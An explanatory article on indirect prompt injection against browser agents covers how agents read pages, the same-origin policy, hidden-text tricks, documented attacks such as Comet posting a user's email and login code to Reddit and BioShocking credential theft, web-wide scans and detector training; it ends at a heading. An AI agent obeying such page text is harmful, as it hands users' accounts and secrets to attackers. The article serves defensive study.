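# Prompt injection against browser agents: hidden page text, forged requests and poisoned storage

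## What a browser agent reads, what it may do, and what browsers protect

A browser agent is an AI system that observes web pages and acts on them for a user by following links, typing into boxes, pressing buttons and submitting forms. A large language model, a program that takes in text (and often images) and produces text, chooses each step. Some browser agents are separate programs that control a browser from outside. Others belong to an agentic browser, a browser with an agent built in or added as an extension, such as Perplexity's Comet, OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas or Google's Chrome with Gemini. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual layout, in which the ordinary browser window is unchanged, the assistant sits in a side panel, and both the user and the agent can work on the page.

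Web pages carry text from many people, some of them hostile. In a prompt injection attack on a browser agent, someone other than the user puts text on a page, and the agent reads it and follows it as if the user had asked for it. The damage depends on what the agent can reach from its browser and on the rules for keeping websites apart, which browsers enforced long before agents existed.

### One task, step by step

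Suppose a user is signed in to webmail in one tab, has a long forum thread open in another, and asks the agent to summarise the thread. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025), a study from Purdue University and Perplexity, uses nearly the same task as its opening example.

The software around the model, which developers call the harness, captures the page in a form the model can process and sends it with the user's request. The model replies with an action, such as opening the second page of the thread. The harness carries out that action in the browser, captures the resulting page and sends it to the model. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer or needs something from the user. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a paper on defending such agents, calls this cycle the observe-then-act loop. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (Mudryi, Chaklosh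 and Wójcik, 2025) lists typical actions: going to an address, extracting content from the page, entering text in a field and submitting a form.

The same few actions an agent uses to read a forum can also send an email or buy a laptop. The effect of a click is especially hard to predict, because it depends on the page's scripts and the server behind it. As Zverev and colleagues point out, a click may follow a link or delete an account, and the harness cannot tell in advance which. This makes it hard to let an agent browse without also letting it do things like send emails or delete accounts.

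*AgentTell* (2026) reproduces part of the standing instructions in version 0.13.1 of Browser Use, a popular open-source agent, which show roughly what the model receives at each step. It gets the user's request, a record of earlier actions and their results, and notes on files and unfinished items. It also gets the current address, the open tabs, a numbered list of page elements the agent can click or fill in, the visible text, and a screenshot with boxes around the clickable parts. The model receives all of this as one input.

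Agentic browsers keep a running record, which Wang and colleagues call an interaction history. This affects privacy because data from one page stays available to the agent after it moves to another. If the user had earlier asked the agent to find a booking number in the mailbox, the number would still be in the record while the agent read the forum.

### How a page reaches the model

A person looking at the forum sees a picture that the browser has drawn. The agent may work from something rather different.

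The browser keeps an internal tree of everything on the page, including elements it does not display, called the Document Object Model (DOM). An agent can take its text from the DOM or from the accessibility tree, a simplified description that browsers produce for screen readers, in which each item has a role (button, link, heading) and a name. In the version that Zverev and colleagues use, a Submit button becomes a single line with its role, its name and a short reference code, and the model presses the button by giving the code. The remaining option is a screenshot, in which the agent looks for the button and then acts with mouse and keyboard, much as a person would.

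*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) classes OpenAI's Operator and the computer-use agents from Anthropic and Google as screenshot readers, Browser Use as a DOM reader, and the web-surfing agent in the AutoGen framework as a reader of the accessibility tree. In practice the classes overlap. According to *GapLeak* (2026), Browser Use combines the DOM with the accessibility tree. Its standing instructions, as noted above, also provide for a screenshot.

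How an agent reads a page affects what an attacker can put in front of the model. A screenshot agent must scroll to see the bottom of the thread, whereas an agent with the DOM may get the whole thread at once, along with text hidden from human readers. But an agent that has only the DOM can miss words inside an image. Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) note in *Mind the Web* that written text reaches every type of agent, that text inside pictures reaches agents with some form of vision, and that agents combining methods are open to both.

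In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven agentic browsers in late January and early February 2026, using the latest stable versions on a Mac. All seven read parts of the page beyond the visible scroll area. They could also read the personalised pages that a signed-in user sees, though Atlas in its Agent Mode did so only if logged in.

### Cookies, sessions and the browser the agent runs in

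Websites use cookies, small pieces of data that they store in the browser, to recognise returning users. *Cookies and Session Management*, a chapter of the CS 161 textbook from the University of California, Berkeley, describes the usual process. When a user logs in with a valid name and password, the server generates a session token and sends it to the browser as a cookie. The browser returns the cookie with later requests, and the server uses it to identify the user. This signed-in state is called an authenticated session.

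The session token that a server checks doesn't show who or what sent the request. Hossen (2026) explains in *The Agent Clicks Approve* that a web application therefore treats each request an agent sends from a signed-in browser as the user's. Google keeps stored passwords out of the model's direct reach in Chrome, according to Parker (2025) in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, but an agent doesn't need the password to use a session that is already open.

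A browser attaches the user's cookies to a request even when another party caused the request and doesn't know what the cookies contain. Security engineers have long regarded this as a weakness. Bingler (2026) calls it "ambient authority" in *Cookies*, the current draft of the internet standard for cookies. The web address determines what the server acts on and the cookie supplies the permission, but nothing guarantees that the user chose the address.

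How much of this authority an agent carries depends on where it runs. Shapira and colleagues distinguish three arrangements.

| Where the agent runs | Signed-in sessions | Files on the user's computer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension in the user's own browser | All those the user has open | Depends on the extension's permissions | Do Browser |
| Fresh browser on the user's computer | None at the start; the user can sign in during the task | Within reach | Browser Use |
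| Remote browser on a provider's servers | None at the start; some services let the user sign in and keep the session for next time | Out of reach | OpenAI's Operator |

An agent built into the user's everyday browser belongs with the extensions for this purpose. Parker, writing about Chrome, says a compromised agent does more harm in a local browser because the sites where the user is logged in are exposed. Extensions can also have further powers. Roesner and Kohlbrenner advise particular caution with Claude for Chrome because, as an extension, it can insert its own scripts into pages.

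In the forum example, how much an attacker can gain from the same hostile comment depends on where the agent runs. If the agent is an extension, it can open the user's mailbox in another tab. If it runs in a fresh local browser, there is no mailbox to open, although there may be documents on the disk. A remote browser has neither until the user signs in to something, which many useful tasks require.

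### Origins and the same-origin policy

Browsers separate websites by origin. *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011) defines an origin as three parts of a web address: the scheme (`http` or the encrypted `https`), the host name, and the port, a number usually left at its default. `http://example.com/` and `http://example.com/path/file` have the same origin because the path does not count. `https://example.com/` differs from both in scheme, and `http://www.example.com/` differs in host name, so each has a different origin. The scheme matters because someone on the network can tamper with an unencrypted page, and could otherwise use it to access the encrypted version of the same site.

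The same-origin policy bars a script from one origin from reading data that belongs to another. *Same Origin Policy*, a page from the web standards body W3C, says the policy is meant to let people visit sites they do not trust without those sites interfering with their sessions on honest ones. A script on the forum cannot read the webmail tab, but it can send a request to the webmail site. The policy restricts reading across origins far more than sending because, according to W3C, a ban on sending would also ban links between sites, and there would be no web without those links.

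The policy also applies inside a single page. An iframe is a page embedded in another page, often from a different origin, and advertisements are commonly embedded this way. The browser displays both pages but, if their origins differ, prevents each from reading the other's content. In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's example, an attacker's page embeds a bank's page. Even if the bank permits the embedding, the attacker's scripts cannot see what is in the frame.

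This protection treats everything within one origin alike, a limitation that matters a good deal once an agent is involved. Barth mentions universities that host students' pages under a single host name, so all the students' sites share an origin. A forum can have the same problem on one screen, because the operator's buttons, strangers' posts and the user's private messages may all come from one origin. Zverev and colleagues observe that only the operator knows which is which.

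The policy also restricts scripts, not users. Wang and colleagues stress that a user who copies a paragraph from one site and pastes it into another breaks no rule, because the user knows about the transfer and has chosen it. An agent can do the same copying without anyone having chosen it, which undoes the separation between sites. It may not need a second tab to do so. In tests by Roesner and Kohlbrenner, Atlas in Agent Mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet all read the contents of iframes from other origins. Brave's Leo, Edge with Copilot, Firefox's AI mode and Atlas outside Agent Mode did not appear to read iframes at all, even from the same origin.

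Finally, the web's security model treats ordinary text as harmless. Browsers grant authority to content according to its type. According to Barth, an image has none, while a web page and the scripts in it have the full authority of their origin. Sites that publish strangers' contributions therefore try to keep scripts out of them. When they fail, a stranger's code runs as though it were the site's own, which is called cross-site scripting. A forum comment that contains only English sentences rightly passes these checks because it can do nothing in an ordinary browser. That is no longer assured when a language model reads the comment and then chooses the browser's next action.

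### Indirect prompt injection

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places text in content that an AI system reads, and the system follows the text as if it were an instruction from its user. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). Until then, researchers had mostly thought of prompt injection as something a user does by typing words that override the instructions of an application's developer. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that the attacker need not be the user or have any contact with the system, and can simply leave the text where the system will later fetch it.

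They demonstrated this on Bing's chat service, which then ran on GPT-4, and on code-completion tools and test applications of their own. In one case they used the Bing sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, which could read and summarise the page the user had open. Instructions on the page affected the model's behaviour. The sidebar was a forerunner of today's side-panel agents, and the main addition since then is the ability to click.

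The attack works because a language model has no built-in boundary between data and instructions. A word processor only displays the orders in a letter, since its own instructions are program code and the letter is not. A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the forum thread as one sequence of text fragments, and computes its next output from the whole sequence. Developers try to mark the parts. For example, the standing instructions of Browser Use, which *AgentTell* reproduces, label each part of the input and give the user's request the highest priority. But the labels and the priority rule are text in the same sequence, and they affect the output only as far as the model has been trained to follow them. Greshake and colleagues compared processing untrusted text with such a system to running arbitrary code.

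Developers now train models to prefer the user's instructions over those in a page. This training helps, but it has not produced a reliable boundary. Parker, writing for Chrome's security team, describes the model that plans the agent's actions as "inherently vulnerable" because it is exposed to web content.

Even with better labelling, an agent would still have to take some guidance from the pages it visits. For example, it needs to follow a line at the foot of the forum thread directing readers to page two for the rest of the discussion. Shapira and colleagues exploited this need with what they call task-aligned injection, in which the hostile text is presented as help with the user's request and does not contradict it. A filter that looks for commands to disregard the user would miss such text. The agent would have to judge whether the advice serves the user, and people sometimes get that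 wrong too.

In *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), Trail of Bits, a security firm that attacked several agentic browsers, blames inadequate isolation rather than the model. It says developers quickly attached agents to browsers and gave them the same access to data and credentials as the user. The two explanations are compatible, since the model's confusion lets the attacker in and the lack of isolation determines how far the attacker gets. Roesner and Kohlbrenner observe that where an agent can read across origins, the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

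### Who can place the text

Zverev and colleagues describe three positions from which an attacker can reach an agent, and Parker lists the same three for Chrome.

The owner of a website controls everything on it, including the parts visitors do not see and the forms an agent might type into. The owner still has to get the agent to visit, either by deceiving the user or by ranking high in search results. Wang and colleagues also count an attacker who has taken over someone else's site as an owner. Another of their examples is a Google Form, which anyone can create with whatever content they like. The form is on Google's domain, so a reputable host name does not show who wrote the content.

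Someone who posts on another party's site has much less room, often only a text box, but benefits from the site's audience and reputation. Product reviews and forum comments are examples, and Shapira and colleagues add emails and shared documents. Anyone who knows a user's email address can therefore put text before an agent that reads the mailbox, without breaking into anything. In the forum example, every member can do the same by posting, and the user has no reason to distrust the site.

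The supplier of an embedded frame, typically an advertiser, can place content on pages it neither owns nor posts to. Advertising networks also let buyers choose an audience, and Shapira and colleagues mention advertisements aimed at a particular bank's customers. In an ordinary browser, the same-origin policy prevents the advertisement from reading the page around it. The advertisement's text reaches the agent only if the agent reads frames, but the advertiser may then be able to use the agent to attack the surrounding page.

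Parker reports that Google's automated test attacks on Chrome's agent give priority to social media posts and content delivered through advertisements, because of their broad reach.

### Wrong answers, leaked data and unwanted actions

An attacker who gets text into the agent's input may want several different things, and they do not all require the same access.

The least demanding attack makes the agent give a wrong answer. For example, the agent might summarise the forum thread but leave out complaints about a product, or report a consensus that does not exist. Greshake and colleagues described false summaries, concealed sources and undisclosed advertising, and worried that the confident tone of language models could lead people to accept them. The attack requires no signed-in session and no clicks, so an assistant that can only read pages is as vulnerable to it as a full agent.

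A leak requires private data that the agent has seen or can open, and a way to send it out. The agent may send it through a form on the attacker's page, a public comment, or just a web address, because visiting an address that contains private information sends that information to whoever runs the server. Parker gives this as the reason Chrome checks addresses that the model generates. A leak can also happen within a single site. Zverev and colleagues give the example of an agent posting confidential account details as a public comment on the site that holds them.

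Unwanted actions change something, as when the agent makes a purchase, sends a message, deletes a file or grants a stranger access to an account. The attacker needs the user's authority, and therefore the user's session, but may not be after information. Security researchers call this a loss of integrity, while a leak is a loss of confidentiality. One step can cause both, as when an agent forwards a private email.

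Zverev and colleagues aim their defences at leaks and unwanted actions. Both have to pass through the browser, where software can inspect the click or request and stop it. A false summary goes straight from the model to the user, so these checks don't catch it. The user may not notice the error either, because they asked for the summary to avoid reading the thread.

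## Text that the agent reads and the user does not see

A forum member who wants to misdirect other people's agents can post the text openly, but then anyone reading the thread can report it. Many published attacks avoid this by using hidden page text, which the agent reads but a person looking at the page does not see or would not notice.

Whether text counts as hidden depends on the agent as well as the page, because hidden text is text that the agent receives but the screen does not show. Response headers, for example, are lines of technical information that a server sends ahead of a page and that browsers never display. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, confirmed 15,387 instructions to AI systems on the public web and found about half of them in headers. A crawler that stores the server's whole response would collect the header instructions,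 but they pose no threat to a browser agent that works from the DOM, the accessibility tree or a screenshot, because that agent would not receive them.

### Where the mismatch arises

The simplest kind of hidden text is text in the DOM that the browser does not draw. Style rules can tell the browser to leave an element out, make it fully transparent or shrink it to almost nothing. *PhantomLint* (2025), a paper on finding hidden prompts in documents, notes that one of these rules removes the element from the layout, while another leaves an empty space where the text would have been. The DOM also holds developers' comments, image descriptions and metadata for search engines. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) lists characters with no visible shape as another place for text meant for a model. Agents that use only screenshots do not receive any of this text. Other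 agents differ in how much of it they pass to the model. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that three of the eight agent configurations they tested read hidden elements.

Text can also be hidden by matching its colour to the background, such as white on white. The browser still draws this text, so a check for undrawn elements misses it. *PhantomLint* calls this the most common method and mentions academic papers with prompts in white lettering. In January 2026, Khodayari and colleagues reloaded the pages where they had found 4,608 instructions in ordinary page elements. About a third of the instructions had gone, and a few pages would not load. They classed 2,703 of the remaining instructions as concealed and 236 as visible. Colour or contrast was the most frequent method of concealment, with 2,397 cases. However, their test flagged any contrast ratio below 4.5, the minimum that accessibility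 guidelines set for ordinary text. Plenty of pale grey text on honest sites also falls below that, so a reader who looked closely could probably make out some of the 2,397.

Other text is out of view because it is off screen, under another element, or behind a control that the reader has to click. Khodayari and colleagues counted 1,860 instructions under overlapping elements and 1,802 outside the visible window. These counts overlap because one instruction often used several methods. This text is the hardest to call hidden, because a person can often scroll or click to reach it, and the definition depends on whether they would.

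Screenshots keep the agent close to what a person sees, as Kang and colleagues note, but they may still contain hidden text. Software can pick out shades that people hardly notice, so a picture that looks blank to the user may contain text the agent can read.

The web address is also part of the agent's input. In October 2025 the security firm LayerX disclosed an attack it called CometJacking, which put the instructions inside a link. According to the newsletter AI Central, Perplexity's Comet browser could then send out data from the user's connected services with no visible sign, and Perplexity at first classed the report as having no security impact. The linked page need not contain anything hostile. Few people read a long address to the end, even when it is on the screen.

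A server can also send an agent a different page than it sends a person, a practice that Chen and colleagues call agent-targeted cloaking. In October 2026 they fetched pages from 4,705 popular sites, both under the names that AI agents declare and as an ordinary browser. Only four sites included text addressed to AI systems in the agents' version but not in the browser's. One of them, a major news publisher, gave AI agents a bank's sponsored text that it left out of the page for people. An agent that shares a browser window with its user gets the same page as the user, so cloaking is mainly a problem for agents that fetch pages separately.

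### Brave's tests of Comet and Opera Neon

The best-known demonstrations come from Brave, which makes a browser with its own assistant, Leo, and so competes with the companies whose products it tested. Brave gives dates but no version numbers. In two of the three cases below, the vendor acknowledged the flaw and issued a fix.

In *Agentic Browser Security* (August 2025), Chaikin and Sahib describe a test on a Reddit post. One comment contained instructions behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until the reader clicks on it. The user did nothing except press Comet's button for summarising the page. Comet looked up the user's email address on their Perplexity account page and started a login that made Perplexity send a one-time code. It opened the user's Gmail, where they were already signed in, and read the code. Then it posted the address and the code as a reply to the Reddit comment, which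 gave the attacker enough to take over the Perplexity account. Chaikin and Sahib attribute the flaw to Comet passing part of the page to its model without distinguishing it from the user's request.

Brave reported this flaw on 25 July 2025. Perplexity acknowledged it two days later and put in a first fix, which Brave found incomplete on 28 July. The flaw appeared to be fixed on 13 August, and Brave published its post on 20 August. Brave later added a note saying that further testing had shown Perplexity still had not fully dealt with this kind of attack, and that it had reported the problem again. The trade site PPC Land quotes Perplexity's head of communications as saying the vulnerability was fixed. Both statements could be true if Perplexity had blocked the attack in the demonstration but not its variants. Any fix for prompt injection is hard to check because an attack that fails when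 retested shows only that one particular text no longer works.

*Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, published by Chaikin and Sahib on 21 October 2025, describes an attack through a Comet feature that lets users capture an image of a page and ask about it. The image contained instructions in faint light blue text on a yellow background, and Comet extracted the words and followed them. Chaikin and Sahib suspect that text-recognition software extracted the text, but they could not confirm this because Comet is not open source. The attack works in fewer situations than the one on Reddit, since the user has to capture the part of the page that contains the instructions. Brave reported the problem on 1 October and gave notice the next day that it planned to publish. Its timeline records no reply or fix. According to PPC Land, Perplexity's security team published a post on 22 October calling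 malicious prompt injection an unsolved problem.

Brave tested Opera Neon while the browser was still in early access. In *Prompt injection flaw in Opera Neon* (October 2025), Chaikin and Sahib put instructions in a fully transparent element on their own page. When the user asked for a summary, the agent opened the user's Opera account page, copied the email address and sent it to an outside server. Brave reported the flaw on 14 October. Opera closed the report as "Not Applicable" three days later. On 20 October, Opera told Brave it had closed the report by accident and asked it to delay publication.

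Opera says its intake system rejected this report for lacking written steps, and that staff found it during a routine check on 20 October. They had a fix in production that night. Brave's retest on 21 October indicated that the fix worked.

Opera rated the risk as low. Its staff could reproduce the attack only 10% of the time, and the user had to visit a particular page and then give the right command. These limits are not very reassuring, because the command was a request to summarise or analyse the page, which is what people use these assistants for. Even at a 10% success rate, the attack can still affect many users if the page draws enough visitors.

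Brave has continued to find such flaws. In June 2026, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported Brave's findings on Mozilla's Tabstack and on Cotypist, which suggests text for the user to accept and cannot browse on its own.

### Honest pages hide text too

Web designers hide text for good reasons. A search button that shows only a magnifying glass needs a label for screen readers, and a collapsed menu hides its entries until someone opens it. Spoiler tags, like the one in the Reddit case, are normally a courtesy to readers. A hidden menu entry and a hidden instruction can look the same in the DOM, so hiding is weak evidence of a text's purpose, and someone has to judge the content and who put it there.

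Some text for AI systems is public, but a visitor would not normally come across it. Chen and colleagues found that 17% of the 6,648 domains they reached publish a file called `llms.txt`, which is meant for language models. On about 70 sites, the file includes directions for the model to use a supplied description, favour the site's own pages over outside sources, or recommend named products. In tests, models' answers followed these directions more often when the file contained them, even under a standing instruction to treat retrieved content as untrusted. A user who asks for a neutral comparison of laptops would presumably object to a shop influencing the answer this way, even though the shop has not hidden the file.

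### An attack in plain view

On 29 June 2026 LayerX published an attack it calls BioShocking, after a video game in which a character is brainwashed. The user opens a page with a puzzle and asks the agent to play. The puzzle rewards wrong answers to simple sums, and the agent learns to give them. The game then sends the agent to an address that leads to the code repository of the user's employer, and has it copy what it finds there. The agent can open the repository because the user is signed in. It copies login credentials from the repository and enters them in the game. LayerX's account does not mention any concealed text.

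LayerX used a plain text file in a test environment, so no real credentials leaked. It reports that the attack worked on all six products it tried.

| Product | Date reported | Outcome, according to LayerX |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas | 30 October 2025 | Fixed |
| Comet | 20 October 2025 | Closed or ignored |
| Fellou | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Genspark Browser | 30 October 2025 | No response |
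| Sigma Browser | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Claude's Chrome extension | 26 January 2026 | Patch failed |

LayerX sells browser security, including protection for AI browsers, so it has an interest in alarming results. Its report omits version numbers and how often the attack failed. I would also be cautious about its explanation that the wrong sums draw the agent into a fantasy in which its safety rules no longer apply. A simpler possibility is that the agent did whatever the game required because the user had told it to play. Testing a second page with correct sums and the same last step would have helped distinguish these explanations, but LayerX describes no such test.

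The puzzle also doesn't fit well with the usual account of prompt injection, in which the agent mistakes a page's text for the user's wishes. Here the user asked the agent to follow the page's rules, though not to hand over credentials. The destination of the next address stayed hidden, even from a user who read every line of the puzzle.

A Google DeepMind classification, summarised by The Decoder, distinguishes attacks on an agent's perception from attacks on its reasoning. The first group includes instructions placed in comments, style rules, image metadata or accessibility tags. Attacks on reasoning use loaded or authoritative-sounding content to distort the agent's conclusions. BioShocking is an attack on reasoning, so giving the agent a more accurate view of the page would not have prevented it.

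### Removing hidden text before the model reads it

If the problem is that the agent and the user see different versions of a page, one remedy is to remove whatever the user cannot see. *The Cognitive Firewall* (2026) describes a prototype that does the first step, finding the hidden text, inside the browser. It goes through the text on the page, gets each element's final style from the browser, and compares the result with the DOM. This method easily finds transparent text like the text Brave used against Opera Neon.

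The prototype concentrates on transparency and font size and leaves colour contrast as a possible extension. This is a large omission, because Khodayari and colleagues found 2,397 instructions that used colour or contrast, compared with 1,358 in tiny type and only 20 that relied on transparency. A size check would catch some of the contrast cases, because authors often combine tiny type with matching colours, but it would miss text of normal size in the same colour as the page.

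A contrast check needs a threshold, and loosening it to keep pale but readable captions also lets faint lettering through. Text inside an image has no style to inspect, so any filter that works on the DOM would miss the words in Brave's screenshot test.

Stripping hidden text also removes things the agent needs. An agent that reads the accessibility tree identifies a picture-only button by a label that users don't see. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) points out that many sites already have incomplete accessibility information, and that an agent may then be unable to tell which control opens a hidden dropdown or date picker. A filter that deleted more labels and menu entries would make this worse. Removing everything outside the visible window would force the agent to scroll through the forum thread screen by screen. Removing developers' comments would do less harm, since an agent that books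 flights or reads forums has little use for them.

*Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026) tested such cleaning in systems that retrieve web documents to answer questions. Removing hidden text, off-screen text, and tricks that use invisible or look-alike characters made models follow injected instructions less often. The paper warns that the cleaning may also lower recall, so the system finds less of the relevant material.

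Converting a page to plain text is different from stripping out its hidden text, because the conversion deletes the markup but can keep the hidden words. Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise pages that contained injected instructions. The models followed the instructions in 3.9% of runs on plain text, compared with 1.1% on a structured snapshot of the page, probably because the snapshot preserved clues about what was visible. In plain text, a hidden instruction looked like any other sentence. The experiment tested only summaries, not whether an agent would have gone on to act.

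Even a perfect filter for hidden text would not stop prompt injection, because visible text can also carry the attacker's instructions. Brave found that Fellou, another agentic browser, showed some resistance to hidden instructions but still followed visible ones. The user only had to ask Fellou to go to the attacker's site, because the browser sent the page's content to the model even without a request for a summary. Chaikin and Sahib reported this on 20 August 2025 and published it on 21 October, and their timeline lists no fix.

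*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses no instructions. An attacker posts a product review or comment that imitates the format in which a harness lists the elements of a page. The model may mistake this text for a real button, and the agent then clicks an element the attacker chose while it continues with the user's task. The paper demonstrates the attack on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser. Anthropic and Google acknowledged the reports, and Nanobrowser had not replied when the paper appeared. A filter for hidden elements would not remove the review, because the review is visible. Detectors, which classify text by its content, are a separate defence.

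### What hiding does for an attacker

Fellou and BioShocking show that an attack can work without hidden text. The model's failure to separate page content from the user's request is the same whether the text is visible or hidden, and hiding the text gives it no extra authority. Hiding it does keep people from noticing it, including the user, the forum's other readers and its moderators, who might delete the comment before an agent reads it.

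How much an attacker needs to hide an instruction depends on its content. In the collection by Khodayari and colleagues, 99% of the instructions tried to replace the model's task outright. Almost anyone who saw such a sentence in a forum would find it strange, so an attacker has good reason to hide it. Advice that looks like part of the page, or a puzzle that the user wants solved, can stay visible. The study searched for known phrases, which finds blunt instructions more easily than subtle ones. Its figure of 87% not visible therefore describes blunt instructions and may overstate how often attackers in general need to hide their text.

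Hiding text also has drawbacks for the attacker. Most screenshot agents can't read it, and Khodayari and colleagues suggest that detectors could treat invisibility as a warning sign. Hiding text also becomes less useful as people delegate more of their reading to agents. A user who asks for a summary of a 200-post thread is unlikely to read post 140, so an attacker has little need to hide text there.

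## Injections found on live websites, and how well models detect and resist them

Brave and LayerX showed that a prepared page can take over a browser agent. Their tests do not show how many such pages exist on the live web, how often a model would recognise one, or how often an agent would obey it. Different kinds of study answer these questions, and a reassuring result on one is weak evidence about the others. Accounts of prompt injection often confuse them, treating a count of hostile pages as a measure of danger, or a detector's accuracy as a guarantee that agents are safe.

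### What scans of the web have found

Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for phrases typical of prompt injection. Brunner, Liu and Pande described the results in *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026). Each monthly snapshot of the archive holds two to three billion pages, mostly static ones such as blogs and forums. The archive skips sites behind a login, so it lacks most social media.

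Most of the early matches were harmless, because research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection quote examples of it. Google therefore used its Gemini model to check whether each suspicious passage fit the page around it, and people reviewed what remained.

Many of the genuine cases were pranks, such as hidden text that changes an assistant's tone. Some site owners wanted AI summaries to include extra context, and others wanted assistants to recommend their business over competitors. Still others tried to keep AI systems away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data and several to delete files on users' computers. It thought the deletion attempts were unlikely to work, and it saw little sign of the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

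Google reports that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gives no counts, so this could mean a rise from 50 cases to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. It also does not say whether it adjusted for differences in size between snapshots.

Unit 42, the research group of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, used the company's monitoring data for *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026). The most common aim of the injections was to make an AI system produce irrelevant output, at 28.6%, followed by destroying data at 14.2% and getting past AI content moderation at 9.5%. One live page contained instructions for agents to send $5,000 to a payment account, another to buy running shoes, and a third to sign the user up for a paid plan.

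The most elaborate page advertised military glasses in what Unit 42 describes as a scam. It contained 24 injection attempts, all meant to make an AI ad reviewer approve it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked on a deployed ad reviewer.

Unit 42 concludes that attackers are now actively using indirect prompt injection, which sounds more alarming than Google's account of experiments and pranks. The accounts differ partly because Unit 42 rates an injection by the harm it would do if it worked, so a command to delete a database counts as critical even on a hobbyist's page. Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, also sells protection against these attacks. Both reports provide evidence of attempted attacks, but neither gives a number of victims.

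Khodayari and colleagues point out that neither report estimates how common injections are. In their own scan of 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, they confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight in a million. This is a minimum, because they searched for known phrases and could not see pages behind a login.

Site operators had placed 80.6% of these injections. Only 1.8%, on 127 pages, were in comments or other posts by visitors. Across the whole collection, which includes injections found through two other search services, the most common aim was to make AI systems produce garbage. Thousands were meant to protect personal or copyrighted material or to expose bots, and only 13 were meant to extract secrets.

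Other injections look more like ordinary crime. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, the security firm Forcepoint found texts aimed at financial fraud, data destruction and the theft of API keys, which programs use like passwords. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites and took this as a sign of organised tooling. Copying is a simpler explanation, since Khodayari and colleagues traced 95% of their cases to 54 templates.

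In July 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reported two campaigns that the security firm Zscaler had found. One was a payment scam disguised as software documentation, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. The attackers had pushed their sites up the search rankings so that agents were more likely to find them.

### Injections that a working agent met

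*BrowseSafe++* (Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) starts from pages that a deployed browser agent read between 1 September 2025 and 21 September 2026, rather than from a web archive, which contains many pages that no agent will ever visit. It extends BrowseSafe, an earlier test set of 14,719 pages with synthetic injections. Perplexity, which makes Comet, co-wrote both studies. Its staff could study pages that outsiders cannot see, but the company has an interest in the results, which favour a detector that *BrowseSafe++* introduces.

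The study chose candidate pages using the agent's existing screening for injections. It kept all of the roughly 603,000 pages that a classifier had flagged, plus up to 3,000 pages a day that matched any of 25 suspicious text patterns. Removing duplicates left 1,092,957 candidates.

Three models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash) then judged twice whether each page contained an operative injection, meaning an instruction that tries to redirect an agent from its task. Pages with at least four yes verdicts out of six stayed in, which left 58,036 pages, or 5.3%.

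The 5.3% figure is the share of attacks among candidates that had already raised suspicion. It leaves out ordinary pages that raised none, so it does not show what share of all the pages agents visit contain an attack. Calculating that would require the total number of pages the agent read, which the study does not report.

The 5.3% is more informative about the screening. Even if all 58,036 pages came from those the classifier had flagged, only about one in ten of its flags would have been correct by the three models' standard. The collection also lacks any attack that both the classifier and the text patterns missed. Most of the attacks it does contain are bluntly worded, with 37,095 of the final 38,675 injections labelled as explicit in style.

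The pages came from real browsing, including email and shared documents, so the researchers masked personal details and had a model rewrite the text around each injection with fictional names. They left the injections unchanged. After several rounds of checks, 32,187 of these pages remained. Adding 6,488 pages from the older BrowseSafe set brought the total to 38,675.

About 18% of the injections in BrowseSafe++ try to extract data, compared with 13 of the 15,387 that Khodayari and colleagues found in the web archive. Some of the 18% come from the older synthetic set. Much of the remaining gap probably exists because agents open mailboxes and shared documents that a crawler cannot reach. A classifier meant to protect users is also more likely to flag attempted data theft than a prank.

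### Why each attacked page has a clean copy

Ordinary web pages contain many harmless instructions, some addressed to AI systems. Unit 42's report, for instance, opens with a request that AI agents treat its examples as educational and not follow them. A detector has to distinguish such text from an attack.

If researchers collect attacked and clean pages separately, a detector can score well without learning this distinction. For example, if most of the attacked pages are forum threads and most of the clean ones are news articles, the detector could learn to recognise forums instead. It would pass a test drawn from the same collection but flag every forum in real use.

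BrowseSafe++ therefore pairs each attacked page with a control, a copy without the injection. The topic, layout and harmless instructions match, so only the injection can explain a difference in the detector's verdict. Each page comes in four versions: HTML (its source code), Markdown (plain text with simple formatting marks), an accessibility tree and a screenshot. The injection must appear in all four. The researchers therefore had to move or discard text that a screenshot would not show, so the results are mainly about visible text.

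Zhang and colleagues used 29,500 pairs to train two small detectors called BrowseSafe-Guard, one for text and one for screenshots, and kept 9,175 for testing. Training corrects the detector when it misclassifies either page in a pair. It also adds a penalty for each pair, ln(1 + e^(m − a + c)), where *a* is the attacked page's score, *c* is its clean copy's score, and *m* is a margin of 0.5. The penalty shrinks as the attacked page's score rises above its copy's, which encourages the detector to rely on the differences between the two pages.

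### What the detection scores mean

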